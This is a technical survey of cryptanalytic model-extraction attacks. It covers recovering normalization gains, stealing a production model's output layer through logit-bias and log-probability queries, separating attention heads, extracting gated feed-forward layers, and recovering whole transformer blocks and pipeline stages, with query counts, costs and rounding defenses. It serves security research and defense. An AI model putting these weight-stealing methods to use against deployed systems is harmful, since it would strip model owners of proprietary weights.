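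The gains can't be separated from the next weight matrix, because only their products with the weights affect the output. A gain of 2 followed by a weight of 3 has the same effect as a gain of 1 followed by a weight of 6. The query, key and value matrices all take the same normalized vector as input, but this doesn't separate the gains either, because doubling one gain and halving the corresponding weights in all three matrices leaves their outputs unchanged. The observer can set every gain to 1 and recover the products. LayerNorm's biases similarly become part of the next layer's bias.

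### When the observer sees the input

In most current language models, including Llama, normalization comes before each part of the block, so the first normalization in a stage acts on the activation the observer recorded. To compute the normalized vector, the observer needs only this activation and ε, which Zheng and colleagues treat as public. The observer can then use that vector in place of the activation when solving for the next matrix.

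Normalization barely changes the number of tokens needed. RMSNorm multiplies each activation by a positive number, which can't make independent activations dependent, so the query matrix in the running example still takes 2,048 tokens. With LayerNorm, the observer has one fewer direction to solve for but also has to find the bias, so the total is again 2,048. If ε were secret, the observer could try the usual values and keep the one that fits.

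Normalization causes more trouble for an attacker who chooses inputs. Lengthening or shortening a probe has almost no effect, so the attacker can't measure how the layer responds to changes along the probe's direction. In the critical-point attack on a ReLU layer, the difference between the Jacobians therefore lacks the component of the neuron's input weights along that direction. This component is zero at a critical point if the neuron has no bias. If it has one, the attacker needs another critical point of the same neuron to find the missing component and the bias.

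### When the input is hidden

The block's other normalization acts on the sum of the incoming activation and the attention output, and this sum never leaves the stage. The sum's length depends on attention weights that the observer doesn't yet know.

Suppose the hidden vector is (1, a), where a is an unknown weight, and the next layer multiplies the first normalized number by another unknown weight w. If a is 1, RMSNorm gives (1, 1), and the first number contributes w to the output. If a is 7, RMSNorm gives (0.2, 1.4), and the first number contributes 0.2w. In general, the contribution is w/√((1 + a²)/2), so the observer can't find a and w by solving linear equations.

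However, the difficulty comes down to one unknown number per token. Suppose that attention and the feed-forward part were both linear, so that the hidden vector was xB and the block's output was

y = xB + xBW/r,

where r is the root mean square of the hidden vector. If the observer knew r for every token, the matrices B and BW would both enter linearly. Each output would then have 2d unknown weights, and 4,096 tokens would be enough in the running example, provided that r varied between tokens. Zheng and colleagues use a similar idea on real blocks, where they guess the scale, solve linear equations and use the solution to improve the guess.

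A stage with four blocks like the running example's has eight normalizations, and only the first has a visible input.

### Normalization after the sublayer or across a batch

Published extraction attacks on transformer blocks assume that normalization comes first. For other arrangements, we can get a rough idea by counting equations.

The original transformer design normalizes after each part of the block, so y = RMSNorm(x + F(x)), where F is the attention or feed-forward part. The observer sees the input x but not the length of x + F(x), because normalization removes it. If F multiplies x by a matrix A, each token gives d − 1 useful equations instead of d. The matrix I + A has d² entries, but its overall scale doesn't affect the output, which leaves d² − 1 unknowns. The observer therefore needs d + 1 tokens, or 2,049 in the running example, which is one more than for an ordinary linear layer.

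In this arrangement the gains can be recovered separately. Suppose a layer with two numbers has gains of 2 and 3, and the observer sees the outputs (2, 3) and (0.4, 4.2). Before the gains, the squares of the two numbers must add up to 2, so

4/γ₁² + 9/γ₂² = 2

0.16/γ₁² + 17.64/γ₂² = 2.

These equations are linear in 1/γ₁² and 1/γ₂², and their solution is 1/4 and 1/9. The observer learns the gains up to sign from the outputs alone. At the running example's width, 2,048 tokens would be enough.

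Batch normalization, which is common in image models but rare in language models, uses the mean and variance of each number across a batch of examples. An observer who sees the whole batch enter the layer can calculate these statistics. An observer who sees only part of the batch can't, but can still treat the normalization and the next matrix as one linear layer with a bias, because the statistics are the same for every example in the batch. With d + 1 independent examples from one batch, the observer can recover this combined layer, in which each row of the original matrix is divided by an unknown standard deviation that differs from batch to batch. If batch normalization acts on hidden values, its statistics also depend on unknown weights and on examples the observer may never have seen.

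### Recovering the last layer from outputs alone

Attacks on commercial language models show how much an attacker can learn from seeing only the output of a normalization followed by a matrix. A language model's final normalization produces a vector called the hidden state. An output matrix W then turns this vector into one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities.

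The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. Suppose, for example, that the hidden state is (p, q) and the logits of three tokens are p, q and p + q. The third logit is always the sum of the other two, and an outsider can discover this from the logits. But a model with the hidden state (p + q, q) and a different output matrix could produce the same logits, so the outsider can't tell which coordinates the model uses.

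Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to attack OpenAI's models with the company's permission. They sent many different prompts and collected the logits in a matrix. Its singular values drop sharply after the first h, where h is the width of the hidden state. The matrix's singular value decomposition also gives W multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix.

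OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, not logits, and let users add a bias to any token's logit. Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 7 and another has a logit of 2. Adding a bias of 10 to the second token raises its logit to 12, so its log probability is now 5 above the first token's. Subtracting the bias from 5 gives the original difference of −5. Carlini and colleagues measured four tokens at a time this way until they had enough logits.

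| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths. For ada and babbage, the recovered matrices differed from the real ones by less than 0.001 on average after the researchers aligned the coordinates. They did not extract the other three matrices, to keep those weights secure.

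The outputs also revealed the type of normalization. Subtracting the average logit vector from each logit vector cancels LayerNorm's bias and leaves h − 1 directions, whereas all h remain with RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues saw the drop to h − 1 in ada and babbage and concluded that both used LayerNorm.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness. In nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since widths are often powers of two and any faulty outputs would have made the model look wider.

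OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response to Carlini and colleagues' attack. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user noticed that since March 3, 2024, the logit bias had no longer affected the log probabilities the model returned, though it still affected which token the model chose. OpenAI still offers the bias on some models. Google's Gemini 3 models don't return log probabilities at all, according to a reply to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*.

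A complete ranking of the tokens from most to least likely reveals something about W even without probabilities. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) recovered an approximate output matrix from the rankings of a 70-million-parameter model. Their method estimates how strongly the logits of different tokens are correlated and assumes that the hidden states are roughly Gaussian. When they limited the rankings to the 512 most likely tokens, the result was further from the true matrix than the output matrix of a similar public model was.

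### The ellipsoid

Normalization also gives an attacker information about W. RMSNorm without gains puts every hidden state on a sphere, apart from the effect of ε, and W turns that sphere into an ellipsoid. In two dimensions, for example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged turns a circle into an ellipse three times as wide as it is tall. An attacker who fits an ellipsoid to the outputs learns how W stretches the sphere.

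Normalization reduces the unknown change of coordinates to a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. A sphere looks the same after any rotation, so we can't tell from the outputs which way the original was turned. Carlini and colleagues proved that this uncertainty is unavoidable. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so normalizing and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then normalizing, even with ε included. A model whose earlier layers all work in rotated coordinates can therefore produce exactly the same logits. Other changes of coordinates would alter the lengths, so Long and colleagues' proposed protocol needs a modified RMSNorm.

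Finding the ellipsoid takes far more outputs than finding W in unknown coordinates. Each output gives only one equation for the ellipsoid's coefficients, so a model of width d with RMSNorm requires d(d + 3)/2 outputs (*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025). For a width of 2,048, that is about 2.1 million outputs, compared with 2,048 for W.

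At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting enough outputs would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, it would have cost about $16.5 million.

With the usual methods, the time needed to fit the ellipsoid grows as d⁶, where d is the width. Finlayson and colleagues timed their program on 64 processors for widths of up to 256. Extrapolated from those timings, the fit for a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years. That estimate depends heavily on the hardware. At a width of 2,048, solving the 2.1 million linear equations directly takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a single data-centre graphics card could perform in days. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since the equations would fill about 35 terabytes at 64-bit precision.

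A direct solution can also fail, because ε puts the hidden states slightly inside the sphere and the best-fitting surface may not be an ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues saw this in small models and switched to a method that allows only ellipsoids. On a model with one million parameters and a width of 64, the method recovered the ellipsoid's stretching, rotation and bias accurately, though it slightly underestimated the stretching because of ε.

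*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) tested how noise affects the two steps, using an artificial model of the same width. The singular values still gave the correct width when the noise was as large as the logits. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise and was about 3.6% as large.

Khilar also examined what can be learned about the layer below from the hidden states. In an artificial example, the inputs to a feed-forward layer covered only 8 of 64 directions, which left 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in its first matrix undetermined.

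If the final normalization and output matrix formed a separate stage, an observer who saw both its inputs and outputs wouldn't need the ellipsoid. The observer would see the vector before normalization, so 2,048 tokens would determine the output matrix with the gains folded in. The recorded inputs would also fix the coordinates, leaving no unknown rotation.

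## Recovering a whole transformer block

A transformer block contains linear layers, nonlinearities and normalizations, and an observer on both sides sees only what enters the first part and what leaves the last. In a Llama-style block, a token's activation x goes through six steps:

1. RMSNorm scales x to a standard size.
2. Attention computes a weighted average of the values of this token and earlier ones.
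3. The block adds the result to x, which gives a hidden sum z.
4. A second RMSNorm scales z to a standard size.
5. The feed-forward part processes the scaled z.
6. The block adds the result to z, which gives the output y.

In symbols, z = x + A(N(x)) and y = z + F(N(z)), where N is normalization, A is attention (which also reads the earlier tokens) and F is the feed-forward part.

Because the observer never sees z, they can't directly tell how much each part changed the activation. If one number in the activation rises from 3 to 10, attention may have added 2 and the feed-forward part 5, or attention 6 and the feed-forward part 1. An observer who knew the attention weights could calculate z, and would then have the input and output of the feed-forward part. If they knew the feed-forward weights instead, they could work backwards from y to z. An observer who knows neither set of weights needs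 another way to begin separating the two parts.

### Attention on its own

For a single attention head, Bhattamishra and colleagues convert attention weights into differences between scores. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, a tiny error in the output can cause a large error in the score difference. For example, a weight of 0.999 corresponds to a score difference of 6.9, and a weight of 0.9999 to one of 9.2. When the outputs have small errors, they shrink the probes to keep the weights between 0.38 and 0.62, which limits the error in the score difference to about five times the error in the weight.

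They also found a way to cancel a ReLU layer that follows attention, provided it has no biases. Each attention score multiplies two tokens, so negating every token leaves the scores unchanged and negates the attention output. Since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, subtracting the response to the negated sequence from the original response removes the ReLU. Later attacks on feed-forward layers and complete blocks also compare responses to opposite inputs.

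With several heads, the attacker sees only the sum of their outputs. Two heads with the same query-key product give every token the same weight, so no input can separate their values. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads and recover the rest. The attacker sends one token q + u followed by m copies of q, and subtracts the output for q alone. Each head then contributes cr/(m + r), where r depends on the head's score for u and c on its value for u. Two heads with c = 2, r = 1 and c = 4, r = 3 give

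2/(m + 1) + 12/(m + 3),

which is 4 for one copy, 3.07 for two, 2.5 for three and 2.11 for four. These four outputs determine the four unknown numbers, but not which pair belongs to which head when the attacker repeats the measurement with other tokens. Kim and Kim match the heads with further queries that add the chosen vectors together.

For H heads and width d, the method takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, each returning one number. The running example, with 32 heads and a width of 2,048, would take about 537 million queries for its attention. The method also assumes exact outputs. If two heads have nearly the same scores, their terms are almost indistinguishable, and Kim and Kim show that this can magnify an error with no general limit.

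Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*, ran a similar attack in finite precision. They recovered six heads at a width of 8 to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹, close to the limit of float64 precision.

Much less is possible in theory for an observer who can't choose the inputs. Kim and Kim list a 2025 method by Chen and Li that learns multi-head attention from random examples, but it assumes that every input number is either 1 or −1, and it only predicts the outputs approximately. Its running time is at most a power of the input size, and the exponent grows as the cube of the number of heads, a cube that is 32,768 for 32 heads.

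### Gated feed-forward layers

The critical-point attack doesn't work on Llama's feed-forward layers because their nonlinearity is smooth. However, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that smoothness doesn't effectively protect a network from extraction. The paper's attack covers ordinary layers, where each hidden neuron applies the nonlinearity to a single weighted sum. In gated layers like Llama's, each neuron also multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. The first sum is called the gate.

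Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, extract such layers when the attacker can choose the layer's input and see its output directly. The nonlinearity in Llama is SiLU, which equals

SiLU(z) = z/2 + (z/2)·tanh(z/2).

Only the first term changes sign with z. Suppose a neuron's gate is 2, its other weighted sum is 3 and its output weight is 1. At the input x it contributes SiLU(2) × 3 = 5.28, and at −x it contributes SiLU(−2) × (−3) = 0.72. Half the sum of these responses is 3, and half the difference is 2.28. If the gate weights had the opposite signs, the responses would be −0.72 and −5.28. Half the sum would be −3, but half the difference would still be 2.28. The attacker can therefore recover most of the neuron from the half-difference without knowing the sign of its gate, then find the sign from the half-sum.

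Before that, the attacker needs the direction of each neuron's gate weights, which comes from the Hessian of each output number, the matrix of its second derivatives. A neuron with gate weights g and other input weights u, both column vectors, adds multiples of ggᵀ and guᵀ + ugᵀ to every Hessian. It never adds uuᵀ, because its output is linear in the sum weighted by u. Changing the input changes the multiples but not the matrices. The attacker estimates many Hessians, finds the space of matrices they span, and searches it for matrices of the form ggᵀ, which play much the same role as the rank-one Jacobian differences of a ReLU layer.

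The half-differences determine the lengths of the gate weights. A neuron's half-difference is proportional to the square of the length of its gate weights for small inputs, and to the length itself for large inputs, where tanh levels off at 1 or −1. Comparing the two cases separates the gate's length from the neuron's other weights. The half-sums then give linear equations for the signs.

Estimating one entry of a Hessian takes four queries, and the number of entries grows with the square of the number of inputs. Shi and Fu therefore began with 192 or 256 of a layer's inputs and set the others to zero. At 192 inputs, the Hessians alone took 9.4 million queries. For two of the models, they then extended the recovered weights in steps to cover all the inputs.

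They tested layers from six public models. The table gives the median relative error on new random inputs. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with a wide range but only two or three significant digits, and TF32 is a format that graphics cards use to speed up matrix multiplication.

| Model | Arithmetic | Inputs recovered | Hidden neurons | Outputs recovered | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | float64 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 128 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
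| Llama 3.2 1B | float64 | 256 | 8,192 | 128 | 0.20% |
| Gemma 3 1B | float64 | 1,152 | 6,912 | 1,152 | 0.49% |
| T5-v1.1-small | float32 | 192 | 1,024 | 512 | 0.31% |
| AMD-Llama-135M | float32 with TF32 | 192 | 2,048 | 768 | 0.87% |
| Kshana-170M | float16 | 192 | 1,536 | 576 | 0.87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one layer | bfloat16 | 192 | 3,072 | 512 | 4.6% |

The float64 results show that the method works on trained weights. In the Llama layer, it found the gate directions of all 8,192 neurons. When Shi and Fu extended the recovery to 512 of that layer's 2,048 inputs, 81% of the recovered weights exactly matched the stored ones after rounding. In the Qwen layers, 84% to 97% were within one rounding step of the stored values. The full-input attack took as many as 28.5 million queries for about 6.7 million weights, or roughly four queries per weight.

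When the target ran in bfloat16, only 2.2% of the recovered weights matched exactly. The typical recovered gate direction was still almost perfect, but the worst was about 87 degrees from the true one, so the attack missed at least one neuron. All the test inputs were random vectors, so the errors on activations from real text could be larger or smaller.

### Getting past attention

Zheng and colleagues removed the need for direct access to either part. They attack a complete block whose feed-forward part is either a ReLU layer with biases or a gated layer like Llama's. The attacker chooses short sequences of activations and sees only the block's output for the last token.

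The attacker starts with sequences of a single token. Because there is only one token to attend to, every head gives it a weight of 1, whatever the head's query and key weights. Attention therefore reduces to multiplying the normalized token by one matrix M, the combined value matrix, which is the sum of the heads' value-output products. The attacker has to find M before knowing anything about the feed-forward part.

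For the gated layer, very small tokens solve this problem. The layer has no biases, so its output shrinks at least as fast as the square of its input, while attention's output shrinks only in proportion to its input. Taking half the difference between the responses to x and −x also cancels the squared terms, leaving an error that shrinks with the cube of the input. Without the constant ε in its denominator, normalization would undo this by scaling small tokens up. With ε = 0.00001, it multiplies a token by at most about 316. Zheng and colleagues use tokens with typical entries of around 10⁻¹⁵, which stay tiny after normalization. The attacker subtracts x from the half-difference, which leaves almost exactly the normalized token multiplied by M, and then solves linear equations for M. Float16 would round such small tokens to zero, so for that format the attack uses somewhat larger tokens and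 dilutes their effect by adding zeros to the sequence.

A ReLU layer with biases can have a nonzero output even when its input is zero, so sending small tokens doesn't remove its contribution. The attacker instead sends several copies of one token followed by zeros. A final token of zero has a query of zero, so all the scores are equal and attention takes a plain average. The hidden sum z is then t·k, where k is an unknown vector that depends on M, and the attacker controls the number t through the number of copies. The second normalization removes the length of z, so the feed-forward part adds almost the same amount for every t. If one coordinate of the output is 7 at t = 1 and 9 at t = 2, the slope gives 2 for that coordinate of k, and the feed-forward part adds 5.

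This first estimate is slightly wrong because ε makes the normalized vector depend a little on t. Zheng and colleagues correct it with what they call iterative scale refinement. They use the estimate of k to calculate the length of z, work out how ε affects the normalized vector at each t, and fit k again. Six rounds are enough in their tests, and every round reuses the same outputs. The fit assumes that no ReLU neuron switches on or off between the sampled values of t.

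Once the attacker knows M, they can calculate z for any single token. Subtracting z from the block's output gives the feed-forward part's output, and normalizing z gives its input. Each further single-token query therefore produces one input-output pair for the feed-forward part.

### Fitting the feed-forward part

Zheng and colleagues fit a substitute to widely spaced inputs rather than search for critical points, because low-precision rounding would obscure the small differences in output. They start with a substitute that is too wide, because one of the correct width often gets stuck, as in Zhong and colleagues' test.

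For a ReLU layer, the first substitute has twice as many hidden neurons as the target. Several of its neurons may end up at the same boundary, and others may do nothing useful. The attacker merges neurons that share a boundary, ranks the boundaries by how much of their effect a linear function can't reproduce, and keeps the top ones, one for each neuron in the target. The attacker then solves linear equations to find which side of each boundary the neuron is active on, and retrains the smaller network.

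For a gated layer, the attacker also trains a substitute that is wider than the target, then calculates the Hessians from the substitute's weights. The remaining steps largely follow Shi and Fu. Rounding does less damage because the attacker doesn't estimate second derivatives from small differences between the target's outputs. The attack also needs far fewer queries. A layer with 256 inputs and 1,024 neurons took 36,864 queries at this stage, compared with Shi and Fu's 9.4 million for the Hessians of layers with 192 inputs and up to 3,072 neurons.

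The largest ReLU layer also had 256 inputs and 1,024 hidden neurons, the same ratio as in the running example. Its neurons' input weights were therefore linearly dependent, a case that the recovery guarantees for random inputs don't cover. The attack still found every neuron from about 164,000 random tokens, so having a hidden layer four times as wide as its input doesn't in itself prevent recovery. But the target's weights were also random, and a trained layer may have neurons that rarely switch between active and inactive or that nearly duplicate each other, which would make the fit harder.

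### Separating the heads

So far, the attacker knows only the sum of the heads' value matrices. To learn about individual heads, the attacker needs the attention output for longer sequences and must work backwards from y to z to get it. Two different values of z may produce the same y, so the attacker also sends the sequence with every sign reversed. This reverses the sign of z, and the two outputs together usually leave only one solution near the starting guess. The search begins with a sequence of identical tokens, for which z is known, and gradually changes it into the desired sequence.

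Zheng and colleagues then use symmetric sequences such as

q + u, q − u, q + 2u, q − 2u, q + 3u, q − 3u, q.

If a head gives all these tokens equal weight, their average is q. If the head's score gives u more weight, the average moves from q towards u by an amount that depends only on that score. The attention output is therefore qM plus one vector per head, each multiplied by a known function of an unknown score. This has the same form as a layer with one hidden neuron per head, so the attacker has to separate eight neurons instead of 1,024. The attacker finds the direction of each head's vector by observing how the output changes around several choices of q, and finds the lengths from the requirement that the vectors add up to uM.

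The attacker completes the recovery with sequences of two tokens, chosen so that the contributions of all heads but one cancel. This reveals that head's value-output product. From these products and a single output, the attacker can calculate all the heads' scores. The query-key product of a head of size 32 has rank at most 32, so the attacker doesn't need to measure all 256 × 256 entries. In these tests, measurements along 64 directions on each side were enough to reconstruct the matrix.

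The last stage adjusts all the recovered weights together until the copy's outputs match the block's recorded outputs. This corrects errors that earlier stages passed on to later ones.

### Accuracy and number of queries

Zheng and colleagues ran 72 extractions across five block sizes, both feed-forward types and four kinds of arithmetic, and all succeeded. The largest gated block had 1,049,088 parameters and the largest ReLU block 788,224, both with a width of 256 and eight heads. The table gives the relative error of the copies' outputs at that size, along with the largest relative error from rounding a single number in each format.

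| Arithmetic of the target | Error, ReLU block | Error, gated block | Rounding of one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| float32 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| float16 | 0.081% | 0.11% | 0.049% |
| bfloat16 | 0.66% | 0.82% | 0.39% |

In the two 16-bit formats, the errors are only about twice the rounding error of a single number. Some of this error comes from the target's own rounding. The copies were run in float64, so even one with perfect weights would not match the outputs exactly. Abad and colleagues' slope measurements had essentially failed in float16, but the format did little harm here. Individual weights were less accurate than the outputs. In the bfloat16 ReLU block, the worst neuron was off by about 3%.

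At the largest size, the attack used 0.26 queries per parameter for the gated block and 0.47 for the ReLU block. In float16, the gated block took 0.32. These figures can be below one because each query returns 256 numbers. If every number gave one independent equation, 1/256 of a query per parameter, or about 0.004, would be enough. The attack used about 65 times that minimum for the gated block and 120 times for the ReLU block.

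Larger blocks need fewer queries per parameter. The smallest gated block, with a width of 16, took 5.2 queries per parameter. Zheng and colleagues give a formula for the number of queries at each stage. For a gated block with the running example's width, 32 separate heads and 8,192 hidden neurons, these formulas add up to about 4.4 million queries, or about 150 times the running example's minimum of 29,700 tokens. Isolating the heads' value-output products one at a time would take more than half of these queries. No one has tested the attack at that size.

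### What carries over to a pipeline

Unlike a real pipeline stage, the blocks in these experiments had random weights, were an eighth as wide as the running example, and didn't share keys and values between heads. They also had no positional encoding, whereas Llama's rotary encoding makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens.

Rotary encoding should affect only part of the attack. The token in a one-token sequence receives an attention weight of 1 whatever its position, so the attacker could still find M and expose the feed-forward part. The symmetric and two-token sequences rely on scores that don't depend on position, so the attacker would have to redesign them.

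A bigger difference is that the attacker chooses every input. Someone who controls the stage before the target could send single tokens, zeros and reversed sequences, but a monitor could easily notice them because they look nothing like ordinary activations. A passive observer sees a single-token case at the start of each text, but these cases may all be identical and would then give only one input-output pair.

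A pipeline observer has one advantage over Zheng and colleagues' attacker, because the stage returns an output for every position. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a sequence of 1,024 tokens is equivalent to 1,024 queries of increasing length. In the running example, a micro-batch returns 4,096 output vectors, but an attacker who saw only the last position of each sequence would get four.

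A passive observer could also try only the last stage of the attack, which adjusts all the weights to match recorded outputs. This stage doesn't require specially constructed sequences, but it does require a starting point close to the true weights, which the earlier stages provide. It is an open question whether an observer could find such a starting point from ordinary text, perhaps by first training a substitute that is wider than the original.

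Attackers who can see activations inside the block have recovered the weights of trained transformers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, studied a form of secure inference that reveals intermediate activations in shuffled order. They undid the shuffling for two small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, and recovered weights that differed from the real ones by between 0.0001 and 0.01. The queries cost about $1. A pipeline observer can't see the activations inside a stage, but the result suggests that trained weights are easy to recover once the inputs and outputs of each part are visible.

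### Stages with several blocks

The minimum number of tokens grows only in proportion to the number of blocks in a stage. Four blocks like the running example's have about 243 million effective parameters, so the observer would need at least 119,000 tokens, or 29 micro-batches. Working out what each block contributed is harder than collecting enough tokens, because the observer can't see the activations between blocks.

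Zheng and colleagues' method for gated blocks shows why it is difficult to separate one block from another. When the input is a single tiny token, the feed-forward parts contribute almost nothing, and each block multiplies the token by some matrix. The attacker can recover the product of these matrices but not the individual matrices. For example, if two blocks together multiply a number by 6, the factors could be 2 and 3 or 1.5 and 4. To separate them, the attacker has to use the nonlinear effects, which are far smaller than the linear ones for small inputs. If a linear effect and a cubic effect are equally large at an input of size 1, the cubic effect is a million times smaller than the linear one at size 0.001. Float32 has about seven significant digits, which would leave about one digit of the cubic effect.

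Residual connections remove uncertainty about which coordinates the hidden activations are in. In a plain stack of linear layers, the values between two layers could be in any coordinates, as long as the second layer reversed the change. In a transformer, each block adds its result to the incoming activation, so the hidden activations should be in the same coordinates as the stage's known input and output.

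*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multilayer Transformers* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack on transformers with several layers. According to Zheng and colleagues, the attack handles normalization before each part, residual connections, known rotary encoding and gated feed-forward layers, which are the main features of a Llama stage. It separates the layers by scaling the inputs and observing how the response changes. The attacker sees the final activation at every position, as a pipeline observer does.

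The tests were run on small artificial models. They used 128-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 34 significant digits, both to run the target and to measure differences between its outputs. Training runs normally use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, so a real stage would round away most of those digits before sending its output. Lin and colleagues' result therefore shows that stacking several blocks doesn't prevent an attacker with nearly exact outputs from recovering their weights. Whether an attacker could extract a four-block stage like those in Pluralis-8B from the activations that a real training run transmits remains untested by this result.

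## Rounding, compression and added noise

The token counts for linear layers are based on exact values, but a real stage rounds its results to 16 or 32 bits. A pipeline may also compress them further before sending them.

An error in a recorded output distorts the estimated weight more when the input is small. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2 and every recorded output is too high by 0.1. An input of 10 gives a recorded output of 20.1, so the observer estimates the weight as 2.01. An input of 0.1 gives 0.3, so the estimate is 3. The second input is 100 times smaller, which makes the error in the estimate 100 times larger.

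### The error of a least-squares estimate

Write the recorded outputs as Y = XW + E, where the entries of E are independent errors with mean zero and variance s². The least-squares estimate is then

Ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY = W + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE.

The last term is the estimation error. For one column of W, its covariance matrix is

(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(s²I)X(XᵀX)⁻¹ = s²(XᵀX)⁻¹,

and the diagonal entries are the expected squared errors of the column's weights. Adding them up over all d_out columns gives

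expected squared error = s² · d_out · trace((XᵀX)⁻¹).

The trace equals the sum of 1/σᵢ² over the singular values σᵢ of X. The typical error in each column along direction i is therefore s/σᵢ. With many tokens, σᵢ² is roughly the number of tokens times the activations' mean square along that direction. An observer can halve the error by recording four times as many tokens, or by finding activations that are twice as large in that direction.

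In the running example, suppose the inputs to the query matrix have a variance of 1 in every direction. Weights with a typical size of 1/√2,048, or 0.022, then produce outputs with a typical size of 1. Rounding these outputs to bfloat16 causes errors of about 0.002. We can take s = 0.003 to also allow for some rounding inside the layer.

For n tokens with d Gaussian inputs, the expected trace is d/(n − d − 1), which is almost exactly 1 for one micro-batch of 4,096 tokens. The typical error per weight is 0.003/√2,047, or 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 0.3% of a typical weight. Roughly the first 2,048 tokens are needed to solve the equations, so only the rest help average out the errors.

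This is close to the precision of the weights, since bfloat16 numbers near 0.022 are about 0.00012 apart. If the layer stores its weights in bfloat16, with no normalization gains folded in, rounding the estimates to the nearest bfloat16 number would recover the exact stored value for nearly two thirds of weights of this size. With ten micro-batches, rounding would recover almost all of them.

A transformer block is harder to measure because its output includes its input. Rounding errors are proportional to the whole number being sent, not just to the block's contribution. If the block adds a vector a tenth as long as the activation, a 0.3% error in the output is a 3% error in that contribution. To compensate, the observer needs about 100 times as many tokens beyond the minimum.

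The same formula applies approximately to a whole block once the observer has a nearly correct copy, because the remaining errors in the weights are small and change the outputs almost linearly. The derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights replace X. If two weights have almost the same effect on the outputs, the observer can estimate the difference between them only imprecisely.

### Directions in which activations vary little

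Suppose the activations have a variance of 10⁻⁴ along one direction, so their typical size along it is 0.01 instead of 1. The error in that direction is then 100 times larger, about 0.0066, or 30% of a typical weight. Reducing it to the error in the other directions takes 10,000 times as many tokens beyond the minimum, or about 20 million in total.

This may not be worth the effort for a working copy. A weight error of 0.0066 multiplied by an activation component of 0.01 changes the output by 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, the same as in any other direction. On inputs like the recorded ones, the errors from all 2,048 directions combine to a typical output error of 0.003, no larger than the errors in the recordings.

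As with a direction missing from the data, the error matters when the copy receives an input with a much larger component along this direction. If the component were 1 instead of 0.01, this direction alone would add an error of 0.0066. The error may also matter to someone who continues training on different data.

The condition number of X in this example is about 100. Wang and colleagues measured a condition number below 100 in the residual stream after removing the extreme activations, so the example is close to the worst case for that data. If the variance along that direction were 10⁻⁸, the error would be 0.66, or 30 times a typical weight, and setting the weights along it to zero would be a better guess.

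Rounding in the observer's own arithmetic can add to the problem. The condition number of XᵀX is the square of X's, so the running sums should use 64-bit precision. Similarly, Long and colleagues keep the condition numbers of the coordinate changes in their protocol low to limit numerical errors.

### Why small steps magnify rounding

Many extraction attacks measure slopes. The attacker subtracts the outputs at two inputs a distance h apart and divides by h. If each output has a typical error of s, the slope has a typical error of √2·s/h. With s = 0.003 and h = 0.01, the slope's error is 0.42, about 19 times a typical weight.

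The error is larger for second derivatives because the attacker divides by h². The usual formula combines three outputs and gives an error of √6·s/h², or 73 in this example. With a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶, as in float64, and a step of 10⁻⁶, the error is about 10⁻¹⁰ in the slope and about 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the second derivative.

A longer step reduces the error, but with a smooth nonlinearity the estimated slope becomes an average over a region where the slope changes. With ReLU, a longer step can switch another neuron on or off. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had this problem even in 64-bit arithmetic.

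Zheng and colleagues cite *Finite-precision error analysis of cryptanalytic model extraction* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) as evidence that the output differences can be as small as the rounding errors, and that these errors grow when the attacker calculates derivatives and solves linear equations. They add that the attacker can't fix this by calculating in higher precision, because the target has already discarded the missing digits.

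A defender could therefore round outputs on purpose. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested this against Carlini and colleagues' attack on small ReLU networks. The attack produced a useful copy in eight of nine runs without meaningful rounding, but in none when outputs were rounded to multiples of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This rounding changed the outputs by only about one part in 10 billion.

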